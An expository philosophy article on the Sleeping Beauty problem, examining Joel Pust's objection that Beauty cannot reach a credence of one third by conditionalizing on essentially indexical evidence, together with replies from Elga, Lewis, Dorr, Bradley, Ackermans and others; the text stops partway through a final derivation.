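# Pust's objection to conditionalization arguments for one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem

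## What is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and how do thirders use conditionalization?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a probability puzzle about a woman who wakes without knowing what day it is and must decide how confident to be that a fair coin landed heads. A popular answer is one third, although she was one half confident before she fell asleep and nobody has told her anything about the coin since. Several defenders of that answer derive it from conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The philosopher Joel Pust objected in *Conditionalization and Essentially Indexical Credence* (2012) that the rule cannot apply here, because on waking she learns something about "now" that she could not have believed to any degree earlier.

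### The experiment and the three answers

On Sunday some researchers explain the procedure to Beauty, who is perfectly rational, and put her to sleep. They wake her briefly on Monday, then put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. If a fair coin lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday; if it lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. The wakings feel exactly alike. When Beauty wakes on Monday, what should her credence (her degree of belief, between 0 and 1) in heads be?

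Elga (2000) introduced the puzzle to philosophy in this form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, crediting the name to Robert Stalnaker and the first examples of the kind to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Elga opens with two quick answers. The first is that Beauty's credence should stay at 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake, so waking gives her no news. The second is 1/3, which is suggested by imagining that the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times. About 500 wakings would follow heads and 1,000 would follow tails, so about a third of all wakings would follow heads.

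A halfer can accept that count and still deny that credence should follow the share of wakings. The same disagreement arises over which credence is most accurate. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, scores a credence h in heads by its squared distance from the truth, which is (1 − h)² if the coin landed heads and h² if it landed tails. Summing the errors over all of Beauty's wakings gives an expected total of ½(1 − h)² + ½(2h²), which is smallest at h = 1/3. Averaging over the wakings within each outcome gives ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is smallest at h = 1/2. Accuracy alone therefore does not settle the matter, and a further principle about how beliefs should change is needed.

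It helps to ask a second question. Suppose that later on Monday, before the drug, the researchers tell Beauty what day it is. What should her credence in heads be then? There are three main positions:

| Position | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads once told it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Most published positions are thirder, according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026). Lewisian halfers are named after David Lewis, who replied to Elga in 2001.

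### Conditionalization

The rule of conditionalization covers a person who learns some proposition E for certain and learns nothing else. Her new credence in any proposition A should equal her old credence in A given E:

new P(A) = old P(A | E) = old P(A and E) / old P(E)

Suppose someone goes to bed with credence 0.3 that it will rain overnight. She is sure that rain would leave the street wet in the morning, and she thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a wet street without rain, because the street cleaners come on some nights. Her credence in a wet street is therefore 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.44. In the morning she sees that the street is wet, so her credence in rain should now be 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.68.

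The calculation divides by 0.44, her credence the night before that the street would be wet, which is what she learned in the morning. If she had been certain that the street would be dry, that credence would have been 0, and division by zero is undefined. If she had had no credence at all in a wet street, not even 0, there would have been no number to divide by. The difference between these two cases matters for Pust's objection.

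The rain example does not depend on the word "now". The sleeper could have written her evidence down beforehand with a date, as "the street is wet on the morning of 5 March", and checked it off that morning. Beauty cannot do this because she does not know the date when she wakes.

### Beliefs that need "I" or "now"

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart because he formed a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry is making a mess would not explain why he stopped, unless we add that he believed he himself was John Perry, which brings the "I" back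 in.

Perry's second example concerns time. A professor who wants to be punctual believes all morning that the department meeting starts at noon. At noon he sits motionless in his office, then gets up and goes. He still believes that the meeting starts at noon, but he has also come to believe that it starts now. Such beliefs are essentially indexical because one cannot state them without words such as "I", "now" or "today". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintained that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he had intended in 1979.

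Perry considers the view that the professor comes to believe a proposition of limited accessibility. At noon, anyone can express this proposition by saying "the meeting starts now". Later, people can still refer to it as the proposition the professor expressed at noon, but they can no longer express it, because the same words then express something else. Perry has no decisive argument against such propositions, but he does not believe in them. He prefers to separate what a person believes from the state in which she believes it. On his account, the professor believes the same thing of noon throughout the day but comes to believe it in a new way.

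Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues instead that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. He imagines two gods who know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. If they found out, they would learn something, even though they already knew every fact about the world. Philosophers now often model these self-ascriptions with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a person and a time in it, and the content of "it is Monday" is the set of centred worlds whose marked time falls on a Monday.

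That set is the same every day, so on this view Beauty can consider "it is Monday" on Sunday evening and reject it. If what she comes to believe on Monday is instead a proposition of limited accessibility, she cannot even consider it on Sunday.

### Elga's argument

When Beauty wakes, she is certain that she is in one of three situations: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2). She can rule out heads and Tuesday (H2) because she would be asleep. Let P be her credences at that moment. Heads is true only if she is in H1, so P(H1) is the answer to the puzzle.

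Elga begins with the two tails situations, T1 and T2. If Beauty learned that the coin landed tails, she would know that she was in one of them. The two feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so she should have equal credence in each under even a very restricted principle of indifference. Hence P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T2 | T1 or T2), so P(T1) = P(T2).

The next step compares the two Monday situations, H1 and T1. It should make no difference to Beauty whether the researchers toss the coin before or after the Monday waking, since they need the result only on Tuesday. We can therefore suppose that they toss it on Monday night and that Beauty knows this. If she then learned that it is Monday, her credence in heads would be her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which Elga takes to be 1/2. Hence P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, so P(H1) = P(T1). All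 three credences are therefore equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/3.

Both steps use conditionalization in reverse. Elga asks what Beauty's credence would be after she learned something, and infers what conditional credence she must already have. In the Monday step, he assumes that her credence in heads after learning "it is Monday" equals her earlier P(H1 | H1 or T1). A double halfer can reject this. If Beauty wakes with credence 1/2 in H1 and some credence in T2, conditionalizing on "it is Monday" rules out T2 and raises her credence in heads above 1/2. To stay at 1/2, she must respond to "it is Monday" in some other way. Builes describes one, which Briggs calls the Halfer Rule. Under this rule, Beauty updates her beliefs about what the world is like only on what her evidence implies about the world, and ignores what it adds about the day. Waking and learning that it is Monday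 are each compatible with both heads and tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2 throughout.

In these steps, Beauty has an earlier credence to conditionalize from, because she is awake and gives Monday a credence above zero before anyone tells her what day it is. Elga does not present the change from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking as a case of conditionalization. He says that Beauty receives no new information, in the sense of evidence that rules out a possible world, but that she comes to treat her own position in time as relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, so with credence 2/3 in Monday, the weighted average is 1/3. This calculation describes her new credences without supplying a rule that leads to them from the old ones, and Elga ends by saying that the case raises a new question about how rational people should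 update.

### Lewis's reply

In his 2001 paper, *Sleeping Beauty: reply to Elga*, Lewis agreed with Elga about much of this, including that Beauty should have equal credence in T1 and T2. But he started from the principle that only new relevant evidence can change a credence. On waking, Beauty learns that she is in H1, T1 or T2. As Ackermans reconstructs the reply, Lewis denied that this is relevant to how the coin landed, so her credence in heads remains 1/2, which leaves 1/4 each for T1 and T2.

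Lewis also let Beauty conditionalize when the researchers tell her that it is Monday. She rules out T2, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. If the coin is to be tossed that night, she is now two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads, which many philosophers have found hard to believe. Lewis replied that learning it is Monday gives her evidence about the future, namely that she is not yet in it, so her credence may depart from the known chance of 1/2. This defence is consistent, but learning what day it is seems a weak reason for that departure.

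Lewis holds that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, while Elga holds that it should be 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. A thirder could settle this disagreement by showing that waking gives Beauty relevant evidence, and that ordinary conditionalization on it lowers her credence in heads.

### The argument from variant cases

Cian Dorr tried to show this in 2002 by changing the experiment slightly. Bradley (2003) describes the case in *Sleeping Beauty*. The researchers now wake Beauty on both days, however the coin lands, and only the drug varies. After tails she gets the original drug, and after heads she gets a weaker one that only delays her memories of Monday. If it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, the first minute of her waking is like any other, and then she remembers Monday.

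During that first minute all four situations are open to her, and she should give each of H1, H2, T1 and T2 a credence of 1/4. Now suppose that the minute passes and no memories arrive. She learns that H2 is false. Nothing has happened to favour any of the other three over the rest, so they keep their proportions:

P(H1 | not H2) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3

This is a plain case of conditionalization, with an earlier credence of 3/4 in the evidence. Dorr also claims that the one-minute delay cannot matter. Beauty in the original experiment knows that H2 is false too, but from the start, so Dorr concludes that her credence in heads should also be 1/3. Frank Arntzenius gave an argument with the same structure in 2003.

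Bradley accepts the result for the variant but denies that it carries over to the original experiment. In the variant, Beauty might have found out that H2 was true. A flood of memories would have raised her credence in heads to 1, so the absence of a flood must lower it. In the original experiment, she could not have found out that H2 was true, because she is asleep if the coin has landed heads and it is Tuesday. Bradley argues that when she wakes, she therefore cannot update on not having discovered it. Ackermans reports that Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) also rejects the analogy, but for a different reason, based on which credences would be most accurate on average, judged from Sunday.

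Bradley's condition looks too strong as a general rule, because people can update on evidence whose contrary they could never have observed. Ackermans offers a counterexample. You know that it is June but have no idea which day, and someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight. If the coin lands heads and it is any day but the first, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds pass and you are alive. You could never have discovered that you were dead, yet you should surely now be confident of tails. Conditionalization gives the same result. You began with a credence of 1/60 in heads on 1 June and 1/2 in tails, so your credence in heads falls to 1/31.

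The survivor does have credences from five seconds earlier, which Beauty may lack. Her credence in heads on waking depends on the credence she gives to H2 before she takes her being awake into account. Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* derives a formula for this by treating all four situations as possibilities and then conditioning on Beauty's being awake. If α is her prior credence that it is Monday given heads, her credence in heads on waking is α / (1 + α). If she splits heads evenly between the two days, α is 1/2 and the formula gives the thirder's answer of 1/3. If she gives no credence to H2, α is 1 and the formula gives 1/2.

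In Dorr's variant, Beauty has a minute in which she has not yet ruled out H2. In the original problem, she can rule it out from the first moment she is awake. Before that she was asleep, and before she fell asleep she knew it was Sunday. Milano recognises the difficulty that on Sunday Beauty is certain that it is not yet the first day of the experiment, so a credence conditional on its being that day appears to be undefined. And if "it is Monday", said on Monday, expresses something that nobody can think on Sunday, then on Sunday she has no credence in it at all, not even zero. This raises the question of whether Beauty has any earlier credence from which she could reach one third by conditionalizing.

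## Why does Pust say that Beauty cannot conditionalize on what she learns?

Conditionalization takes a person from one set of credences to another, so it needs a credence to start from. Pust argues that Beauty has none in what she learns on waking. Ackermans, in *Sleeping Beauty: Why Everyone Should Be a Thirder* (2024), restates his reasoning in order to answer it. On that restatement, the argument comes to this:

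1. A person can conditionalize on E only if she already had a credence in E.
2. What Beauty learns on waking, for instance that the researchers have woken her today, is essentially indexical.
3. Before a given time comes, nobody can have any credence, not even zero, in an essentially indexical belief about that time.
4. So on Sunday Beauty had no credence in what she learns on waking.
5. So she cannot reach her waking credence in heads by conditionalizing her Sunday credences on it.

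Premise 1 follows from the formula, which divides by the old credence in E. The support for premise 2 is that Beauty's only new information concerns the present day. Without using "today", she can say only that she learns the researchers wake her at least once, and she was certain of that on Sunday. She does not learn that they wake her on Tuesday, from which she could infer tails. Premise 3 is the controversial one.

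### No credence and zero credence

Philosophers already knew of a simpler difficulty. Suppose that someone knows at 12:00 what time it is, and at 12:05 learns that it is 12:05. At 12:00 she was certain that "it is 12:05" was false, so conditionalizing on it means dividing by zero. Pust's *A Conflict Between Indexical Credal Transparency & Relevance Confirmation* describes a similar case, in which someone watches an accurate clock go from 09:00 to 09:01. Applied mechanically, the rule would leave all her later credences undefined, but watching a clock for a minute should not wipe out her opinions about the weather. On this description of the case, conditionalization fails in ordinary circumstances and needs repair.

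The 2012 paper describes such cases differently. At 09:00 the clock-watcher rejected a proposition about 09:00. A minute later she uses the same words to express a different proposition, about which she had no opinion at 09:00. Similarly, someone who has never heard of quarks has no attitude to "quarks have electric charge", rather than a credence of zero in it. If this is right, the clock is not a counterexample to conditionalization, because the rule only covers evidence in which a person had an earlier credence.

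The two difficulties also differ in how many cases they affect. Division by zero arises only when the person was certain that her evidence was false. Ackermans points out that it does not arise for someone who has lost track of the day at 12:00 and learns at 12:05 that it is Monday. At 12:00 she might have given "today is Monday" a credence of 1/7, and she can divide by that. Pust's objection may still apply if she could not have had her 12:05 thought at 12:00, which depends on how long a thought about "now" or "today" stays available.

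### Three accounts of indexical belief

Pust gives three arguments for premise 3, one for each of the main accounts of what an indexical belief is. Ackermans finds the three very similar in structure. We can test each account on the sentence "today is Monday", which Beauty thinks on Sunday and again on Monday.

The account Ackermans discusses keeps the traditional view that people believe propositions, each of which is always true or always false. Beauty's sentence is false on Sunday and true on Monday, so it must express a different proposition on each day. On Monday it expresses a proposition of limited accessibility. Beauty can refer to this proposition on Sunday but cannot entertain it, meaning that she cannot directly consider whether it is true.

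A person can refer to a proposition without having a credence in it. On Sunday, Beauty can work out that the proposition she would express on Monday by saying "today is Monday" will be true. If that meant she was certain of the proposition itself, then when she wakes she would doubt something she was certain of on Sunday, even though she has learned nothing against it.

This defence of premise 3 commits Pust to a strong view about accessibility. Ackermans accepts that some propositions may have limited accessibility, but Pust's conclusion requires that all temporally indexical propositions do. To cover every case, Pust must also hold that each of them is accessible only at a single moment. It would follow that "it will rain in five minutes", thought at 12:00, is a different proposition from "it is raining now", thought at 12:05. Ackermans calls this position extreme indexicalism and is not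 sure that Pust holds exactly this view. A milder version would let "today is Monday" express one proposition from midnight to midnight. Even the milder version has to distinguish "today is Monday", thought on Monday, from "tomorrow is Monday", thought on Sunday, because otherwise Beauty would already have had a credence in the former on Sunday.

The two main alternatives are the views of Lewis and Perry. Premise 3 is hardest to defend on Lewis's view, because Beauty can already consider on Sunday whether she has the property of being located on a Monday. A defender has to add that people ascribe properties to themselves as they are at the time. Beauty's Sunday credence is then about where she is on Sunday, and her Monday credence is about where she is on Monday. When her credence changes, she is not correcting a mistake, as she would be if she had been certain that Paris was in Italy and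 then looked at a map. Her Sunday credence of zero is therefore not a prior credence in what she later learned.

It does not help the thirder to insist that Beauty did have a Sunday credence in "It is Monday or Tuesday", and that it was zero because she was certain this was false. When she learns on waking that it is Monday or Tuesday, the formula still divides by zero. If she conditionalized only on "I am awake", her credence in heads would stay at 1/2 instead of falling to 1/3, because she was also awake on Sunday evening and already gave "I am awake" a credence of 1.

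On Perry's view, Beauty believes an ordinary proposition but grasps it in an indexical way. When she wakes on Monday, she is certain that the day after the Sunday she remembers is a Monday, but unsure whether today is. Both thoughts are about the same day, so if credences attached to propositions alone, she would be both certain and unsure of the same proposition. Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, argues that a theory of credence has to take ways of thinking into account, based on cases where a person thinks of one object in two ways and has different credences about it. Pust uses himself as an example. He can be certain of his current credences as his own without being certain that the author of his paper has those credences at 11:01 pm on 3 April 2018, even if he is that author and that is the time.

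Suppose that credences attach to a proposition together with a way of thinking about it. On Sunday, Beauty can think of Monday as "tomorrow" or "the first day of the experiment", but not as "today". She therefore has no Sunday credence in the combination that she comes to doubt on Monday, so premise 3 holds again.

The objection is therefore well supported on two of the three accounts. On Lewis's account it needs an extra assumption, but with or without that assumption, Beauty cannot get from her Sunday credences to 1/3 by conditionalizing.

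### Which arguments does the objection block?

If the objection succeeds, it defeats the arguments that reach 1/3 by conditionalization, but it does not show that 1/3 is the wrong credence. A person who acquires a thought she could not have had before must still have some credence in it, and there may be good reasons for a particular credence that do not come from updating.

Elga's Monday step is an example. Pust can object that Elga assumes conditionalization when he works back to Beauty's conditional credence in heads given Monday. But a thirder could defend that credence directly. When Beauty wakes, she can ask how likely heads is on the supposition that it is Monday. The researchers would then have yet to toss a fair coin, which is a reason to answer 1/2. She does all of this reasoning at one time and learns nothing in the process. A double halfer will reject the answer, since credences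 of 1/2 in H1 and 1/4 in T1 imply a conditional credence of 2/3. But premise 3 gives no reason to reject it.

How much else the objection blocks depends on how long an indexical thought lasts:

| Step | If thoughts about "today" last only a moment | If they last all day |
|---|---|---|
| From Sunday's 1/2 to a new credence in heads on waking | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |
| Elga's step back from learning "it is Monday" | Rule does not apply | Rule applies |
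| Dorr's step to 1/3 when no memories arrive | Rule does not apply | Rule applies |
| Lewis's step from 1/2 to 2/3 on learning "it is Monday" | Rule does not apply | Rule applies |

The objection therefore helps the Lewisian halfer no more than the thirder. Lewis does not need conditionalization to get 1/2 on waking, but he does need it to get from 1/2 to 2/3. If thoughts about "today" last only a moment, Beauty cannot take that step, for the same reason she cannot take Elga's or Dorr's. If those thoughts last all day, she can take all three steps. Even then, she cannot reach a new credence in heads by conditionalizing from Sunday, and a thirder still has to show that Dorr's result for his variant also holds in the original experiment.

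### Does the objection support one half?

Double halfing gains most from this objection. Thirders complain that a double halfer violates conditionalization by staying at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. If the rule does not apply to "it is Monday", she has not broken it. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, had already argued along related lines that his own version of the view only appears to violate conditionalization.

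Defending the double halfer against this complaint does not yet give a reason to adopt her credences. If conditionalization does not apply, it supports neither staying at 1/2 nor moving to 1/3. The double halfer has to add a principle, perhaps that credence in something non-indexical, such as how a coin lands, should change only in response to non-indexical news. Beauty knew on Sunday that the researchers would wake her on Monday and tell her the day, so neither event gives her non-indexical news, and on this principle her credence would stay at 1/2 throughout.

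A thirder will reject this principle, because the dispute is over whether indexical evidence can bear on the coin. The principle also leads quickly to the Halfer Rule. Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) gives a counterexample to that rule, and Ackermans regards the credences the rule produces in that example as untenable.

Pust's answer to the puzzle differs somewhat across his papers. Builes counts him as a thirder because of a paper he wrote with Kaila Draper, *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty* (Draper and Pust 2008), which constructs a new Dutch book argument for 1/3. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person's credences commit her to accepting although together they guarantee her a loss, and in a diachronic one she accepts the bets at different times. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, instead lists Pust's 2012 paper as a defence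 of double halfing, alongside work by Bostrom, Briggs and Meacham. Ackermans adds, partly from correspondence with Pust, that Pust seems to favour a diachronic motivation for the view, meaning one based on how credences should change over time. So Pust does appear to take 1/2 as the answer in 2012, but his objection alone does not establish it.

### The second coin

The best-known objection to double halfers comes from Michael Titelbaum's *An Embarrassment for Double-Halfers* (2012). Titelbaum keeps the original experiment, with the coin toss on Monday after Beauty wakes, and adds a fair coin toss on Tuesday. The researchers make the second toss whether Beauty is awake or asleep, and it affects nothing. When she wakes on Monday, not knowing the day, how confident should she be that today's toss will land heads?

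If Beauty is in H1 or T1, today's toss is the Monday toss, which lands heads in H1 and tails in T1. If she is in T2, today's toss is the idle one, which has a 1/2 chance of landing heads.

| Situation | Credence that today's toss lands heads, in that situation | Double halfer's credence in the situation | Thirder's credence in the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| T1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
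| T2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Today's toss lands heads** | | **5/8** | **1/2** |

The figure of 5/8 depends on the double halfer dividing her credence in tails evenly between the two days. Dividing it differently changes the number but does not solve the problem. If t is her credence in T2, her credence that today's toss lands heads is 1/2 + t/2, which is above 1/2 unless she is certain that it is not Tuesday.

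Titelbaum asks us to imagine that the researchers put the coin in Beauty's hand, tell her that it is fair and has no influence on her present condition, and offer to let her toss it in ten minutes. A double halfer must be more than half confident that the coin will land heads. Double halfers departed from Lewis to avoid this kind of result once Beauty knows the day, but they have a similar commitment before she learns the day.

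Pust accepts the arithmetic but replies in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* (2023) that the thirder's 1/2 has no better support. The thirder relies on direct inference, the practice of setting one's credence in an outcome by its known chance. Direct inference needs a way of choosing between chances when a case falls under several descriptions. Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 using the most specific description for which one knows the chance. Someone who knows what proportion of Swedes ski, and what proportion of Swedes under thirty ski, should use the second figure for a Swede of twenty-five. But if she knows only the proportions for Swedes and for pilots, and the two differ, neither description is more specific than the other, so she cannot use direct inference to set her credence that a Swedish pilot skis.

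Pust argues that Beauty is in a position like the last one. She knows that today's toss is a toss of a fair coin, which suggests 1/2. She also knows that she is in a two-toss experiment, and she knows the chances of its possible outcomes:

- There is a chance of 1/2 that she is awake for just one toss and that it lands heads.
- There is a chance of 1/4 that she is awake for two tosses, one landing tails and the other heads.
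- There is a chance of 1/4 that no toss on a day when she is awake lands heads.

Today's toss is certain to land heads in the first case and certain not to in the last. In the middle case, its probability of heads is 1/2 if she considers today's toss equally likely to be either of the two. The total is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. One inference is about a toss within an experiment and the other is about the experiment as a whole. Pust argues that neither description is logically stronger, so each inference defeats the other and the known chances do not determine Beauty's credence.

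Pust does not extend this defence to Lewis. In the original experiment, no defensible assignment of chances gives the Monday toss a 2/3 chance of heads, so once Beauty knows that it is Monday, nothing defeats the ordinary inference from the coin's fairness. Pust also does not conclude that 5/8 is correct, and he leaves open whether a fuller theory of direct inference would favour either side.

Ackermans replies that a draw would not be enough for the double halfer. On Titelbaum's account, thirders have other arguments for their view, while double halfers depend on direct inference to motivate theirs. Ackermans also denies that it is a draw. If two inferences conflict, at least one must be faulty, but not necessarily both. The calculation that leads to 5/8 starts with a credence of 1/2 in the outcome where Beauty is awake for one toss and it lands heads. That outcome occurs exactly when the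 Monday toss lands heads, so the calculation assumes the halfer's answer to the original puzzle.

Ackermans then argues that this starting point is the faulty one. When Beauty wakes, she knows that either the Monday toss lands tails or it is Monday. In general, if someone is unsure whether "X or Y" is true, learning that it is makes X more likely than its chance alone would suggest. Christian Wallmann and James Hawthorne proved this in 2020 for chances between 0 and 1. Beauty's knowledge therefore counts in favour of tails on the Monday toss, and she should not set her credence in that outcome by its chance alone. No comparable evidence seems to bear on today's toss, so she can set her credence by the chance there. The double halfer has to say the reverse on both points, and Ackermans finds no argument in the literature for doing so.

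This reply is strong against a double halfer who bases her credence of 1/2 on the fairness of the Monday coin. It is weaker against one who holds, as Pust seems to prefer, that she had a credence of 1/2 on Sunday and has had no reason to change it. For her, "today's toss lands heads" is an indexical belief in which she had no credence on Sunday. Her credence in it now has to fit the credences she already holds, so it must be 5/8. Her position is consistent, but she still has to bet at better than even odds on the untossed coin in her hand.

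The reply also depends on the 2012 argument. To show that waking is evidence for tails, Ackermans compares Beauty's credences with those of a rational person who does not yet know that the researchers have woken her. He imagines this person as Beauty dreaming. Pust pointed out to him that if nobody can conditionalize on indexical evidence, such a person could not move from one set of credences to the other by conditionalizing on the waking. Ackermans answers that evidence can be relevant without anyone making that move, and that the move is possible anyway.

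## Can an earlier credence be found for Beauty to update from?

Ackermans claims that the move is possible after all, which requires an earlier time at which Beauty had a credence in what she learns. He looks for that time on the same day, a few hours before she wakes. Other philosophers go back to Sunday and change either the description of her evidence or the rule she applies to it.

### Updating within one day

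Ackermans prefers the milder view, on which "today is Monday" expresses the same proposition from midnight to midnight. On this view, someone who has lost track of the day can condition on learning that it is Monday, as long as she knows that "today" still refers to the same day as before. If she knows at 23:00 that it is Monday and then sits for a while without a clock, she no longer knows whether it is the same day, so she cannot update in this simple way.

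Suppose instead that a thought about "today" lasts only a moment. Ackermans argues that people would still need a way to carry their opinions forward, because otherwise someone who knew at 13:00 that it was Monday would have no reason to believe it at 13:01. He therefore adds a continuity principle. If too little time has passed to change whether a sentence is true, or what it is evidence for, a person's credence in what it now expresses should equal her earlier credence in what it expressed then. When she learns something new, she imagines having learned the matching proposition a moment earlier, conditions on that, and carries the result forward.

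For example, suppose a shop closes only on Mondays, and at 12:00 you have no idea what day it is, so your credence that the shop is open today is 6/7. At 12:05 you learn that it is Monday or Tuesday. Conditioning your 12:00 credences on the proposition that it is Monday or Tuesday at 12:00 gives 1/2, and by the continuity principle your credence at 12:05 is also 1/2.

Pust could correctly answer that this is no longer standard conditionalization, which has no rule for matching propositions. But this answer would help him little, because anyone who thinks that indexical propositions last only a moment needs something like the continuity principle even to explain how people remember what day it is.

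However, neither proposal lets Beauty update on Monday from a credence she held on Sunday. On Sunday, "today" refers to Sunday. The continuity principle does not help, because "today is Sunday" goes from true to false overnight. She needs a credence from earlier on the day she wakes, but in the usual version of the problem she is asleep then.

### The lucid dream

Ackermans supplies an earlier credence by adding lucid dreams to the problem. On both Monday and Tuesday mornings, Beauty dreams and knows that she is dreaming. In the dream she reasons as well as she does awake and remembers what the researchers told her on Sunday. By Tuesday the drug has removed any memory of Monday, so she cannot tell the two dreams apart. The researchers wake her in the afternoon, unless it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads.

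While dreaming, she gives heads and Monday a credence of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so H1, H2, T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. The researchers wake her in every situation but H2, so her credence that they will wake her today is 3/4. When they do, she rules out H2, and her credence in heads falls to (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3.

The calculation is the same as in Dorr's variant. But Dorr's Beauty could have discovered that she was in H2, and Bradley used this to distinguish the variant from the original problem. The dreamer cannot discover this, because in H2 she sleeps through the afternoon, as Beauty does in the original.

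Ackermans does not need a credence of 1/4 in each possibility to refute one half. His 2026 paper assumes only that the dreamer's credence in heads is 1/2 and that she gives some of it to H2. Her credence in H1, x, is then below 1/2. After waking, her credence in heads is x / (x + 1/2), which is also below 1/2. If x is 0.4, it is about 0.44.

Whether Beauty may conditionalize depends on what kind of change waking is. Bradley (2011), in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, separates two ways of acquiring a belief about time. In a discovery, a person learns something whose truth has not changed in the meantime, as when she has lost track of the day and somebody tells her what it is. In a mutation, she has to change her belief because time has passed and it is no longer true, as when she watches a clock go from 09:00 to 09:01. Conditionalization works by ruling out possibilities,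 so it suits discoveries but fails for mutations.

Beauty makes a discovery when she wakes from the dream, because she learns that the researchers wake her on this particular day, and that fact does not change between morning and afternoon. Her beliefs undergo a mutation earlier, when she goes from knowing on Sunday that it is Sunday to wondering in a dream whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

A case devised by Miriam Schoenfield shows the difference. Beauty will wake on ten days and forget each waking. If she was blessed at birth, she will meet a fairy on nine of the days and a demon on one. If she was cursed, the numbers are reversed. She begins with a credence of 1/2 that she was blessed, and on one of the days she sees a fairy. Her credence should now be 9/10, and she can reach it by conditioning the credences she had that morning, before the fairy appeared, on "I see a fairy today." She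 cannot reach it by conditioning her Sunday credences on the same words, because on Sunday they refer to Sunday, when seeing a fairy would be no evidence about her birth, so her credence would stay at 1/2. Bradley, in *Self-Locating Belief and Updating on Learning*, accepts that conditioning gives the right result within a day and that we still need a theory of how beliefs should change from one day to the next.

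### Where do the dreaming credences come from?

If the dreamer could not have reached her credences of 1/4 by conditionalizing, she must have reached them another way. Ackermans argues that nothing relevant to the coin has changed since Sunday. Beauty has stopped believing that it is Sunday and come to believe that it is Monday or Tuesday, and the day of the week has no bearing on how a coin lands. Bradley agrees that a mutation like this should not change her credence in heads. For her credences about the day, Ackermans relies on indifference, since the two dreams are exactly alike.

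The remaining question is whether the coin and the day are independent. Beauty knows the researchers' rule for waking her, which connects the two. Ackermans argues that the rule makes no difference until she learns whether they have woken her. Suppose you are unsure whether it is Monday, and I toss a coin out of your sight. I tell you that in a minute I will raise my hand if the coin landed tails or it is Monday, and otherwise keep it down. You have no reason to change your mind about the coin or the day until the minute is up, when seeing my hand go up would give you one.

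I find nothing in this that Pust has to reject.

Beauty keeps her Sunday credence about the coin, but her credence about the day comes from indifference, a principle about what to believe at a single time. She gets from Sunday to the dream without conditionalizing on anything indexical, and conditionalizes only afterwards. So Pust's conclusion that she cannot reach 1/3 by conditionalizing her Sunday credences still stands.

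A double halfer can accept the dreaming credences and resist the next step. Under the Halfer Rule, Beauty learns nothing about the coin from ruling out H2, so all her credence in H2 moves to H1 and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Ackermans points out that the person who survives five seconds in June would then come to have a credence of 1/2 that the coin landed heads and it is 1 June, whereas conditionalization gives 1/31. This result counts heavily against the Halfer Rule, though a double halfer might look for a different rule.

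### Does the result hold for a Beauty who does not dream?

Ackermans notes that neither Elga nor Lewis says that Beauty's sleep is dreamless, and he argues that it makes no difference whether it is. She dreams on both mornings however the coin lands, so having dreamt is no evidence about the coin or the day. The same credences are rational for two people with the same relevant evidence, so a Beauty who has not dreamt should also have a credence of 1/3.

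Ackermans responds to the objection that the norms of rationality do not apply to dreamers. He replies that philosophers often apply these norms to teams of scientists, which are never awake. He also asks why a Beauty who has not dreamt should ignore the credences she would have had if she had dreamt, since she can work them out as soon as she wakes.

This argument relies on a principle about evidence, not updating. A dreamless Beauty who adopts 1/3 for this reason has not conditionalized on anything. She has worked out what credence she would have had after an update and adopted it. That is enough for a thirder who only wants the right answer, but it does not restore the claim Pust attacked, that Beauty in the original story moves from 1/2 to 1/3 by conditionalizing. Someone who thinks rational credences depend on earlier credences as well as present evidence can also reject the principle.

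### Evidence described without "today"

Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues (2016), in *Sleeping Beauty's Credences*, dispute Pust's argument by name and have Beauty update directly from her Sunday credences. Their approach challenges premise 2, that what Beauty learns is essentially indexical. When she wakes, she has a particular total experience, x, which includes the light in the room and the noise from the corridor. She can describe her evidence as "Beauty has experience x on Monday or Tuesday". This contains no "today", and she had a credence in it on Sunday.

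Suppose there are n equally likely experiences, and that what she experiences on one day is independent of what she experiences on the other. If the coin lands heads, she wakes once, and the probability that she has x is 1/n. If it lands tails, she has two chances, and the probability that she has x at least once is 2/n − 1/n², subtracting the case in which she has it on both days so as not to count it twice. Heads and tails were equally likely, so her new credence in heads is

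(1/n) / (1/n + 2/n − 1/n²) = 1 / (3 − 1/n)

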